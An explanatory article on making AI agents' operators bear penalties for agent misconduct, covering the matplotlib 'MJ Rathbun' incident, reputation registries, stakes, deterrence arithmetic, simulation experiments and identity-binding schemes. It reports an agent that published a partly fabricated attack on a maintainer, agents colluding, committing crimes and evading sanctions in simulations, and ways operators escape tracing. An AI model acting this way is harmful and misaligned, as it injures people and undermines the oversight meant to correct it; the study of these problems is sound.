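# Principal-mediated accountability: how penalties on an AI agent reach the person who runs it

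## What does it mean for a penalty on an AI agent to reach its operator?

Principal-mediated accountability holds an AI agent to account by making whoever runs it bear the consequences of its conduct. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as paying, posting, contracting or running code, with little human direction. Kolt (2026) gives the early example of an agent OpenAI released in January 2025, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries and book flights. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and should answer for it. Lawyers and economists call the operator the "principal", which gives the arrangement its name. A website can ban an agent and a marketplace can rank it lower, but the software owns nothing, so these measures work only if they leave an operator worse off. A case from February 2026 shows what happens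 when nothing connects an agent to its operator.

### The matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. After a surge of poor AI-written code, the project required a human who understands the change to vouch for each new contribution. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent then searched the web for information about him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Some of the details were made up. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where readers had followed a link straight to its blog.

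The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. No company hosted it, so none could switch it off. Shambaugh wrote that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for it in theory, but that it was impossible to find out whose computer it was running on. Setting up an OpenClaw agent requires no proof of identity, and Moltbook, a social network for such agents, asked only for an unverified X account. The agent posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

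Later that month the operator came forward, still anonymously, and described the project as a social experiment. According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduced, the operator had kept the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and had rotated between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything it did. The operator supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words. After the attack the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

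It is unclear how much of this to believe. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. The evidence for the first possibility includes a log of activity on GitHub, where matplotlib keeps its code. By Shambaugh's reckoning, the agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. These estimates come from the person who was attacked, and no outsider can check the operator's story.

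Shambaugh could still reply in public, which he did. He could also ask the operator to shut the agent down and ask GitHub to preserve the account as a record; the account then went inactive. He had found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. An American court might have gone further. *Online Defamation*, an article in a Princeton legal journal, explains that a plaintiff can seek a subpoena ordering an internet provider to identify an anonymous speaker, and that judges weigh the plaintiff's interest against the speaker's right to free speech. A private individual who sues must also show that the speaker was negligent, which is hard to do without knowing who the speaker is. Shambaugh's posts mention no attempt to go to court.

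Without the operator's name, nobody could sue them for damages, fine them, or stop them from opening another account. Colleagues and employers could not think less of them either. As far as the posts show, the operator lost only a disposable account and received some hostile comments addressed to a pseudonym.

### Identifiers, registries, scores and stakes

MJ Rathbun had an identifier, meaning a name, account or number by which others can recognise an agent from one action to the next. But it lacked a binding, which is a recorded and checkable link between that identifier and the operator. Bindings can be made in very different ways, and some keep the operator's name private.

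A registry is a list of identifiers with information attached. One open example is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single company controls). According to *AgentValve* (2026), the programs that implement it have been live since January 2026. ERC-8004 defines an identity registry where agents sign up, a reputation registry that collects feedback about them, and a validation registry where they can request independent checks of their work. An agent can sign up without a verified person behind it.

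A reputation score summarizes past feedback so that a stranger can use it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) distinguish a reputation's level (how good the reviews are) from its maturity (how much evidence supports them). An average of 4.9 out of 5 from three customers is worth less than the same average from three thousand. They treat level and maturity together as a kind of capital, because a better and older record brings in more business. A bad review therefore costs money only to someone who would otherwise have kept using that record.

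A stake works more directly. It is money or tokens that someone deposits in advance and can lose after misconduct; taking some or all of it is called slashing. On a blockchain, the deposit usually sits in a smart contract, a program stored on the ledger that moves funds when the conditions written into it hold. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) combines these pieces. Agents deposit stakes and build up reputations under smart contracts, a chain of ownership links every agent to a human, and rewards and sanctions pass along that chain to the human. The design assumes that owners who bear the consequences will keep their agents in line, and that if most owners are reasonable, the agent population as a whole will behave acceptably.

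It can be hard to identify an AI agent's principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a common-law definition of a principal as a person who agrees that another person may act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, with power to change the principal's legal position. Under this definition, one party gives the orders and gets the benefit. With AI agents, different parties often fill these roles. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the law firm Jones Walker discusses, the airline was the chatbot's operator even though a customer was using it. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

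The split between the person who runs an agent and the person it serves is more awkward when the agent spends the user's money. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a brief on agents' conflicts of interest, describes a travel agent that compares prices with what it has learned of the user's tastes and willingness to pay, then buys the tickets with stored payment details. If a company hosts that agent, the company runs it but the traveller is the one it serves, and a booking that earns the company a commission may be a poor one for the traveller. Srinivasan (2026) notes that legal debate usually distinguishes a developer who builds the system, a deployer who integrates it and a user who directs it. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not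 by itself settle how the three should share liability.

To deter misconduct, a penalty must reach whoever can change the agent's instructions, take away its tools or turn it off. Charging the traveller for the host company's misconduct would leave the agent unchanged. The question of whom to penalise did not arise in the matplotlib case, because the person who started the agent was also the one who wanted to see what it would do.

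### The chain from misconduct to loss

Whatever the design, a penalty reaches an operator only if four things happen in order:

1. Someone detects the misconduct.
2. Someone traces it to a particular agent.
3. Someone traces that agent to its operator.
4. The operator suffers a loss that they feel and can act on, by correcting, supervising or stopping the agent.

Detection took no effort in Shambaugh's case, and neither did finding the agent, which had published under its own identifier. The search for the operator failed, so the operator lost nothing.

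The same week, the news site Ars Technica covered the story and printed quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication, its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility, and readers left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement. Shambaugh called this an example of trust and reputation working as they should. Both cases involved publishing AI-generated falsehoods about the same man, and the plainest difference is that only Ars Technica was a publisher readers could identify, with a reputation to lose.

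Tracing can also succeed when the agent does not identify itself. After a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the rogue agents were eventually traced to OpenAI, according to an article in AI Frontiers. The article warns that a malicious operator who hides their involvement would be harder to find, and that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse.

The two tracing steps are separate, and a system can do one well without doing the other at all. A blockchain can prove which cryptographic key sent a payment without recording who controls the key. A company may know which customer opened an account but keep no reliable log of which agent on that account did what. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses the term "thin identity" for the connection between an AI's actions and the humans behind it, and compares its function to banks' know-your-customer checks.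 The connection is harder to maintain when, as in the paper's example, one agent starts seventeen copies of itself and hands parts of the job to other companies' models.

The nominal size of a loss matters less than its effect on the operator. Gatta and colleagues point out that the cost of a ruined reputation depends on how long it takes the operator to rebuild one and how expensive that is. If a new identity earns as much as the old one within a week, a ban costs the operator a week's income.

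### When the expected penalty is large enough

The standard arithmetic of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Becker assumed that people commit an offence when the utility they expect from it exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. Let Y be the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction, and U the person's utility function. The expected utility of offending is then

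EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

For someone indifferent to risk, utility is money and the expression simplifies to Y − pf. Let G be the extra gain from the offence, which is Y minus what honest conduct would have earned. To deter the offence, pf has to be larger than G, so that offending earns less on average than honest conduct.

Becker's p covers everything that lies between the act and the punishment. For an AI agent it helps to split it along the chain. Let d be the chance that someone detects the misconduct. Let a be the chance of attribution once they have detected it, which includes both tracing steps, from act to agent and from agent to operator. Let c be the chance of collecting the penalty once they know the operator, and L the loss that follows. The condition for deterrence becomes

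d × a × c × L > G

Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so the multiplication does not require the steps to be independent of one another.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator would gain 1,000 dollars from misconduct and lose 5,000 if the penalty reached them. If the probabilities of detection, attribution and collection are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 5,000 = 1,050 dollars, slightly more than the gain. If attribution falls to 0.3, the expected penalty drops to 630 dollars and the misconduct becomes profitable, although the nominal penalty has not changed. The two amounts are equal when attribution is just under 0.48. Even an attribution probability of 0.5 is demanding, because it requires identifying both the agent and its operator. It could stand for an 80% chance of identifying the agent followed by a 62.5% chance of identifying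 the operator.

In theory, a larger penalty can make up for weak attribution, unless attribution is zero. With attribution at 0.3, raising the loss to about 7,940 dollars restores deterrence against a 1,000-dollar gain. At 0.01, which may be too high an estimate for an agent like MJ Rathbun, the loss would have to be about 238,000 dollars.

In Becker's model, catching offenders uses up resources, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another, so the cheapest policy for offenders indifferent to risk is a tiny chance of conviction and an enormous fine. This policy transfers badly to AI agents because an operator cannot lose more than they own. Becker also cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on crime than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, since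 severity would have the larger effect on people who dislike it. These 1960s statistics on crimes such as burglary and car theft are weak evidence about people who run software, but they give some reason to spend on attribution before raising fines.

The condition also assumes that the operator chooses the misconduct. If the 75% estimate is right, the operator of MJ Rathbun did not choose the attack and gained only the time saved by not reading what the agent published. In *Bots and Boundaries*, which discusses the same case, the software consultancy madewithlove argues that the useful question is whether the operator took reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, whatever they intended.

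The arithmetic can follow that shift. Suppose supervision costs s and lowers the chance of an incident from q₀ to q₁. A self-interested operator will supervise if

(q₀ − q₁) × d × a × c × L > s

If reading the agent's drafts would cut the chance of an incident from 10% to 2%, it would save the operator 84 dollars on average, using the expected penalty of 1,050 dollars from the first calculation. An operator who values an evening of their time at more than that won't spend it reading drafts, even though the same penalty was enough to stop deliberate misconduct. The calculation also assumes that supervision works, which depends on how much control operators have over their agents.

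### Four ideas of accountability, and what the victim gets

Deterrence aims to prevent future incidents, but someone who has already been harmed wants compensation or a correction. An arrangement can serve one of these purposes well and the other badly. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe China's national identity system for agents. They distinguish four conceptions of accountability and consider whether each is enough for a legal remedy. The table shows their answers alongside the facts of the matplotlib case.

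| Accountability through | What it relies on | The matplotlib case | Enough for a legal remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Operators or the public can observe what agents do | Public logs showed 59 hours of activity | No |
| Reputation | A lasting public identity with a track record | The name "MJ Rathbun" suffered; the operator's own name did not | No |
| Prevention | Limits that block harmful acts beforehand | A project rule kept the code out; nothing blocked the blog post | No |
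| Attribution | A reliable path, open only through due process, from an act to a definite legal person | No such path existed | Yes |

He and colleagues give three reasons for their claim. Observing an anonymous actor, even in perfect detail, does not identify a defendant. Damage to a wrongdoer's reputation does not repair anything for the person harmed. Preventive limits always let some harm through, and that harm has to be resolved afterwards. Their claim covers only acts with legal consequences, such as fraud, injury and breach of contract, and they regard the other three conceptions as useful complements.

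This is hard to dispute as a point about courts, since a lawsuit needs someone to sue. However, attribution is what the paper's system supplies, and the paper predates the system's launch and reports no measurements from use. The "yes" in the last row is also generous, because a plaintiff with a name still has to show that the operator broke a legal duty, and then has to collect. The name may also be the wrong one. He et al. concede that "definite" does not mean "responsible", because the path can end at a straw principal, a real person who is registered as the operator but does not control the agent.

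Deposits fit poorly into the scheme because a smart contract can slash a stake and pay the money to the injured party without anyone learning who put it up. This is not a legal remedy, but many plaintiffs who win in court never collect their money. The victim can recover no more than the stake, and only on the terms under which it was posted. Shambaugh had no dealings with MJ Rathbun's operator beyond one rejected piece of code, and matplotlib had not asked for a deposit. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog suggested something similar, a charge of about $100 in bitcoin for each submission by an agent.

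## Why not punish the agent itself?

Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* why the law has few ways to punish an AI agent. Agency law keeps human agents such as brokers and lawyers loyal by putting their reputation, income and freedom at risk, and an AI agent has none of these to lose. Punishing the agent would otherwise be simpler, because operators can be hard to find, whereas a misbehaving agent usually has an account that anyone can see.

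An agent can be rated under its own name, but Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that such a rating neither predicts what a language-model agent will do nor disciplines it.

### Eight conditions and four features

Hu and colleagues call such agents "dissociative", after the disorder in which one person has several identity states with gaps in memory between them. They point to four features. An agent's operator can replace any of its parts (the model, instructions, memory store, or tools) without changing its name. New instructions can give the agent a different persona, and long conversations can make its existing one drift. Its memory can be edited or deleted, because training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and anything the agent retains from yesterday is text that other software feeds back to it. Finally, copying an agent costs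 almost nothing.

The paper lists eight conditions that a reputation system needs and matches these features to the conditions they break.

| Condition | What it requires | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Past ratings describe whoever acts next | Swappable parts, free copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable persona, swappable parts |
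| Iteration | The same parties meet again | Changeable persona, swappable parts |
| Memory | Both the rated party and the community remember | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Observability | Others can see conduct, and it is representative | Changeable persona, swappable parts |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad rating costs enough to change conduct | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Swappable parts, free copying |
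| Social learning | Others see the punishment and adjust | Detachable memory, free copying |

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent registries, ties an agent's identity to a wallet address, so an agent can keep its reputation score after the model that earned it is replaced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bookkeeping agent has 2,000 reviews averaging 4.8 out of 5, and its operator switches to a cheaper model whose work earns 3.0. The address and reviews carry over, and after 100 new reviews the average is still 4.7. Hu and colleagues call this config-swap laundering, although it can happen without bad intent, since cloud providers routinely update models under an unchanged name. They suggest tying the identity cryptographically to the configuration, so that any change resets the reputation, but they leave open how fine-grained that tie should be.

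The example is a stronger objection to rating agents than to rating operators. A restaurant also keeps its rating when the chef leaves, but diners can accept that because the owner loses business if the replacement is bad. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about companies, whose reputations work because shareholders, executives and employees bear the losses. They worry that a score attached to the agent will draw attention away from the operator, whom a regulator could reach.

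### Four reasons to punish

Hu and colleagues also examine the four usual justifications for punishment, which they take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and conclude that none justifies punishing an agent.

Deterrence requires an offender who expects punishment when deciding what to do next. The paper describes a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context (the text it works from) that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may apologize and promise to do better, but it loses the record of the punishment when its context resets. Other agents don't learn from the punishment either, because each works from its own context. An operator can preserve the record by saving it and loading it into every session, but experiments would be needed to establish whether this changes the agent's behavior.

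Retribution gives wrongdoers the suffering they deserve, so punishing an agent cannot achieve it if the agent cannot suffer. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 3,559 people who wanted to punish AI systems even though they recognised that this would achieve neither retribution nor deterrence.

Incapacitation prevents an offender from committing further offenses. If a platform deletes one running copy of an agent, an identical copy can start within seconds. But starting it requires files, passwords and paid computing time, so in practice incapacitating an agent means stopping whoever controls those.

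Rehabilitation reforms an offender through experience, but an agent with fixed weights can't be reformed that way. Retraining can change a model, but the paper counts this as a repair by its developers and not as moral growth, though a victim may not care about the difference. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, cite replays of an incident in which a Claude model interfered with public code repositories during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. That model began the attack in 83% of replays, and newer Claude models did so in 0% to 13%. Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the improvement to training, which the developer controls.

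### Do agents respond to penalties?

The best evidence that they can comes from a simulated market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents run two rival firms that each chose how much of two products to make. Firms in this setting often collude by dividing the market, each taking one product for itself. The agents aimed to maximise profit, and after every round they wrote notes, which the software added to their next prompt. In one version, a monitoring program looked for signs of market division and responded with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and in a few cases suspension. Both firms received a notice of their status every round.

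The researchers ran each version 90 times. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules, in 44% when the prompt merely prohibited collusion, and in 5.6% when there were fines. The weights were the same throughout, which counts against the claim that fixed weights rule out deterrence. But the threat alone was seldom enough, since agents received at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs with fines. The notices also explained how to return to good standing, so the effect of losing money can't be separated from that of repeated guidance. The same measures triggered the fines and scored the outcome, so the agents may partly have adapted to the measures.

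A fine mattered to these agents because they had instructions to make money. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested agents with more varied instructions in CoordX World, a simulated town where ten agents, all running on a Grok model, could work, talk and vote but also punch, intimidate, steal and burn down buildings. One agent, Anchor, had an instruction in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict". The table gives total crimes over five runs of each version.

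| Enforcement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 39 |
| Penalty if a witness's report was upheld | 249 | 18 |
| Penalty whenever a signed record confirmed the report | 251 | 9 |

The other nine agents behaved as deterrence theory predicts. They seem to have responded mainly to the description of the rule in their prompts, since penalties were rare and the version with signed records produced only 11 proven reports. Anchor's behavior got worse. In a follow-up study that let agents report crimes from anywhere in town, Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties, and the median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also attacked the agents who had reported them.

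Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that a penalty which leaves an agent's prompt unchanged may leave its conduct unchanged too. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, which its profile called for. But the penalties may also have been too small to deter crime. By the researchers' rough calculation, an offender gained 80 points of influence from an intimidation and lost 210 for a proven report. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points with signed records and 34 with witnesses. Both are below the 80 points gained, so an offender that only weighed gains against losses would also have continued. The study was also small, used one model and ran no significance tests. The researchers had helped design the record-keeping protocol they were testing, although they registered their hypotheses in advance.

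Hu and colleagues would rather constrain and monitor agents beforehand than punish them afterwards, and CoordX World gives some support for this. When the software refused every attempt to use a crime tool, no crimes occurred in any run. But such a rule has to cover every harmful action. In one run that allowed a limited number of crimes, the agents used up their quota of intimidation and then started punching.

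In other experiments, sanctions made some agents less cooperative. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used a public goods game in which four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how much to put into a shared pool. Each point contributed pays 0.4 points to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses. In one version, players could spend a point to take three from someone else. That option raises contributions among humans, but it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. These were small open-weight models, with step-by-step reasoning mostly switched off, so the result may not apply to the stronger agents now in use.

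Agents may also avoid places where penalties apply. In the simulated marketplace of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents could sign contracts with a penalty for breach. They treated the clause as a risk and mostly stayed away, completing 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in a market without contracts. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues' summary, reasoning models often avoided the sanctions and lived off others' contributions, while some simpler models joined and cooperated. An agent that reasons well about penalties may therefore use some of that ability to escape them.

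Reputation seems to influence agents less than fines do. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of social dilemmas, found that models cooperated much less when given information about a partner's past than when they played the same partner repeatedly. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. If the customers reading a reputation score are also agents, a good score may earn its owner very little.

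Field data from Moltbook, the social network for agents, are mixed on whether feedback changes agents' behaviour. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that upvotes and comments barely influenced what agents wrote next. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents posted more after a post did well. These findings can both be true, since the first concerns content and the second mostly volume. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that strict limits in the agents' instructions changed behaviour overnight, while softer guidance had little effect.

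### The case for holding the agent to account anyway

*How to Count AIs* accepts that tracing each act to a human is necessary but argues it will not be enough. The paper compares an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Holding Wal-Mart liable makes sense if a manager ordered the killings, encouraged them or could easily have prevented them. But in most such cases, only the employee knows about the killings beforehand, and the employee can prevent them by not committing them. Operators of AI agents are often in Wal-Mart's position. They may have taken reasonable care, and checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves them.

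For these cases, the paper proposes that the law establish "thick identity", meaning that it would identify an AI as a single lasting actor with stable, coherent goals and aim the sanction at those goals. The AI need not be conscious. Agents already change course when a tool fails or an option becomes expensive, and the paper predicts that they will take legal penalties into account in the same way.

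Punishing the wrong unit would achieve nothing. The paper describes identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna is blamed whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If both are content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will work. Copies of a model could resemble either pair of twins, depending on whether they share goals. As a remedy, the paper proposes a new kind of company that AIs run and humans own.

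CoordX World exposes a gap in this argument. Anchor was easy to tell apart from the other agents, and penalties reached it 54 times, but none of them set back its goals. To design an effective penalty, a court would have to know what the agent is pursuing, and a new prompt can quickly change that.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) defends direct sanctions for agents whose owner is dead or impossible to identify. It draws on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. A court could likewise seize the funds of an agent that pays its own server bills, or "arrest" its software. This would stop the agent and might compensate its victims. But arresting a ship deters harm through its effect on the owner, who must come forward and settle the claim or lose the ship. If an agent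 has an owner, seizing the agent's funds is another way of penalising the owner.

The better reason to penalize people is that they control what an agent's response depends on, such as the record of a penalty or a profile that calls for conflict. But operators who face penalties may still not use that control well. None of these experiments included an operator who was penalized for an agent's misconduct, and after 54 penalties nobody had rewritten Anchor's profile.

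## How is an agent tied to a person, and must that person be named?

The binding between an agent and its operator can be as weak as a name typed into a web form or as strong as a cryptographic proof that a particular person's agent ran a particular program. Bindings differ in what was checked, who checked it, and what the operator pays to add another agent. A low price makes two kinds of evasion easy. In an identity reset, an operator abandons an agent's damaged identity and returns under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many, for example to write its own reviews.

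### Six ways to bind an agent

The table lists six methods, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Binding | What somebody verifies | Who verifies it | Cost of one more agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared owner | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Claimed social-media account | The operator controls the account | The registry or website | At most, a new account |
| Payment method or identity check | The customer's legal identity | A bank or an identity-checking company | Usually nothing once the customer has an account |
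| Signed delegation credential | A user authorised this agent to do certain things | The service that receives the credential | One more signature |
| Proof of personhood | A real person who has registered only once | The issuer of the credential | Nothing, unless a service limits agents per person |
| Binding of user, code and action | The owner's body, the running program and the permission | The owner's device, an identity checker and the receiving service | One more blockchain contract |

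An operator asked to declare their name can just as easily leave the field blank, invent a name or enter someone else's. ERC-8004 accepts agents in all of these cases. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) proposes an identity framework for open networks, and its threat model assumes that an attacker can register valid identifiers at negligible cost.

Moltbook asked its users to claim an X account. Claiming one shows only that whoever ran the agent also controlled the account at the time. How well this ties the agent to a person depends on how X checks its own users. DiResta recalls in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* that platforms came to rely on phone numbers because they were harder to create than email addresses, until virtual numbers made phone numbers less reliable evidence too.

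A payment card leads to a person indirectly. The platform may know little about the cardholder, but the bank normally knows a name, because international rules against money laundering have ended anonymous bank accounts. A platform can also check identity itself, usually by asking for a passport or driving licence and a short video. DiResta warns that generative AI can now produce photorealistic documents that pass checks based only on uploads. Companies such as Okta and Ping Identity sell a similar service to employers, registering every agent and tying it to a verified person or organisation. He et al. point out that this tie is only as strong as the vendor's checks.

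A delegation credential is a statement, signed by the user, that a particular agent may perform particular tasks, perhaps with a spending limit and an expiry date. The user signs with a private key that only they should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. South and colleagues (2025) proposed adding such credentials to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "Log in with Google" buttons. An agent would then identify itself as acting for the user instead of logging in as the user.

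A signed record of the user's instructions helps with disputes that a name alone would not settle. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks who is responsible if an agent books a trip that exceeds the user's budget. A signed limit would show that the agent exceeded its instructions, and a user who had set no limit could not claim to have set one. But the signature identifies only an account or a key, so someone must still have checked who owns it.

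Proof of personhood establishes that a person exists without establishing who they are. The company World scans a person's iris, converts the scan into a code, confirms that nobody has registered that code before and issues a credential. Other issuers rely on government documents, or on friends and acquaintances who vouch for one another. In the version that DiResta and others proposed in 2024, each issuer gives a person one credential, and each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites cannot use the pseudonyms to link a person's activity across sites. One person can still run a thousand agents on one credential unless the website sets a limit. Biometric checks also fail for some people. In India, failures in the Aadhaar identity system have reportedly prevented eligible people from getting food rations.

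*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most demanding method, which aims to prove together that the registered owner is operating the agent, that the agent is running the registered program, and that the owner permitted the action. In its example, an agent buys a laptop from a merchant's agent. The owner first passes an identity check and sets up a user contract on a blockchain, then creates a second contract for the agent. The agent's contract points back to the user contract and contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's program. A biometric check on the owner's device keeps other people from activating the agent.

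When the buyer's agent contacts the merchant's agent, it sends the owner's signed permission and a zero-knowledge proof that the running program matches the registered fingerprint. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Lin and colleagues' prototype checks these proofs in milliseconds, although producing one generally takes much longer. An owner who adds a second agent needs a new contract for it but not another identity check.

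This is one way to tie an agent's identity to its configuration, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a defence against config-swap laundering, but it would not catch every swap. If the registered program sends its prompts to a model on another company's servers, that company could change the model without changing the program. Ramil and colleagues would add a behavioural fingerprint, a record of how the agent normally performs, so that others can notice when its behaviour no longer fits its declared model. This evidence is weaker than a proof about code, because an agent's behaviour may also change when its work does.

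Ranking the methods by strength hides a trade-off between enforcing bans and identifying the person. Proof of personhood can make a ban hard to evade, because a banned person cannot easily get a second credential from the same issuer, but it doesn't tell a court whom to summon. A payment card is easier to replace, but it can be traced to a bank that has the cardholder's name.

None of the methods makes an additional agent expensive. This is tolerable if penalties reach the person, since an operator with fifty agents and one verified identity has only one identity to lose. If the penalty stops at the agent, the operator can replace the agent for almost nothing, even if the operator's identity was carefully verified.

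### China's national system, step by step

He and colleagues describe a system that withholds the name of an agent's operator from every business the agent deals with but lets a legal authority obtain it. Three public bodies take part. The Ministry of Public Security runs a national service that confirms people's identities online. The State Information Center, part of China's economic planning agency, keeps the records that link agents to their operators. The China Internet Network Information Center, which administers the .cn domain, gives each agent an address that looks like an email address.

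The process has five steps:

1. The operator opens the State Information Center's application, which sends them to the ministry's service. There they pass an identity check that includes a face scan and a test that they are physically present. Each person does this once. A company goes through the national register of organisations instead.
2. The ministry's service confirms to the Center that the person is real and supplies a pairwise reference. This is a number that always stands for the same person in dealings with the Center, while every other service receives a different number for that person. The Center does not learn the name.
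3. The operator installs the Center's connector, a piece of software that runs alongside the agent. The agent keeps a private key and registers the matching public key with the Center, which issues a credential linking that key to the operator's digital identifier. The operator repeats this step for each new agent that has its own connector or key.
4. Whenever the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it generates a fresh signed proof that a verified person stands behind it. The service checks the proof and keeps a record of the call, but does not find out who the person is.
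5. If the call leads to a crime or a dispute, a legal authority compels the Center to hand over the reference for that agent. It then compels the ministry to match the reference to a name.

The ministry records the name behind the reference but not the agent, and the Center records the agent but not the name, so a thief or corrupt official with access to only one database cannot identify an agent's operator. This is what He and colleagues call "split-knowledge binding", and they acknowledge that the barrier is organisational. No technical control stops the state from improperly compelling both agencies.

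Each agency can log its own part of a trace, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs, because doing so would reveal the identities that the split is meant to protect. The system also does not notify a person when a legal authority identifies them.

The records also cover only what passes through the system. If MJ Rathbun's operator had used it and GitHub had required a proof with each call, the agent's code submissions would have been traceable to a named person. But the attack on Shambaugh was a blog post, and if the blog's host had required no proof, investigators would have had to rely on ordinary evidence, such as hosting records. In either case, Shambaugh could not have requested the name himself, because the system's only route for victims is a lawful tracing process.

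Participation was voluntary when He and colleagues wrote. An operator who is careless or plans to do harm can stay out and use services that do not require a proof. The pressure to join therefore depends on how many useful services require one. He and colleagues write that a person who never links an agent is not responsible for it, but this can be true only within the system's own records. Staying out makes an operator harder to find but does not by itself change who is liable.

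The design may weaken reputation and bans. A website receives an identifier for the agent but none for the person, so it cannot detect when someone it has banned returns with a new agent. An agent's record, good or bad, also does not carry over to the same person's other agents. The credentials that DiResta describes would handle this better, because a website that receives a lasting pseudonym for each person can ban that person without having their name.

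The Center can cut off all of one person's agents by revoking credentials at the level of the pairwise reference, and the revocation takes effect at the next call that requires a proof. Under its procedures, it does so only when an authorised government agency formally requests it, so a website that wants to exclude a repeat offender would depend on an official to act. According to He and colleagues, the rules don't yet settle which agencies qualify or how someone could appeal.

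### Has the system launched?

He and colleagues expected a public launch in the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether it launched on time, and no measurements from public use seem to have appeared by early December. He and colleagues promise to report how many agents people have bound, how much misuse occurred and how often authorities traced an operator, but they set no date and warn that government rules may keep some figures secret. They say they will not count an absence of traces as success, because it could mean that the system deters misuse, is still new or has few users.

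Outsiders can do little to check the description. The first author founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns a share of the joint venture that operates it. The other authors work for public bodies involved in the system. The authors disclose these interests and discuss the design's weaknesses at length, but there is only their word that its mechanisms already work in internal testing.

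Other Chinese projects are easy to mistake for this launch. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a briefing on Chinese standards policy, describes seven guidance documents that China's standards authority announced on 26 June. They introduce a domestic protocol for connecting agents, and one of their aims is to improve traceability. In July, officials issued the first 2,000 or so agent identity codes under these standards, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) by the state broadcaster 央视新闻. In October, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, began a trial of its own identity network for agents and invited outside users to apply, according to *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* in the financial newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times).

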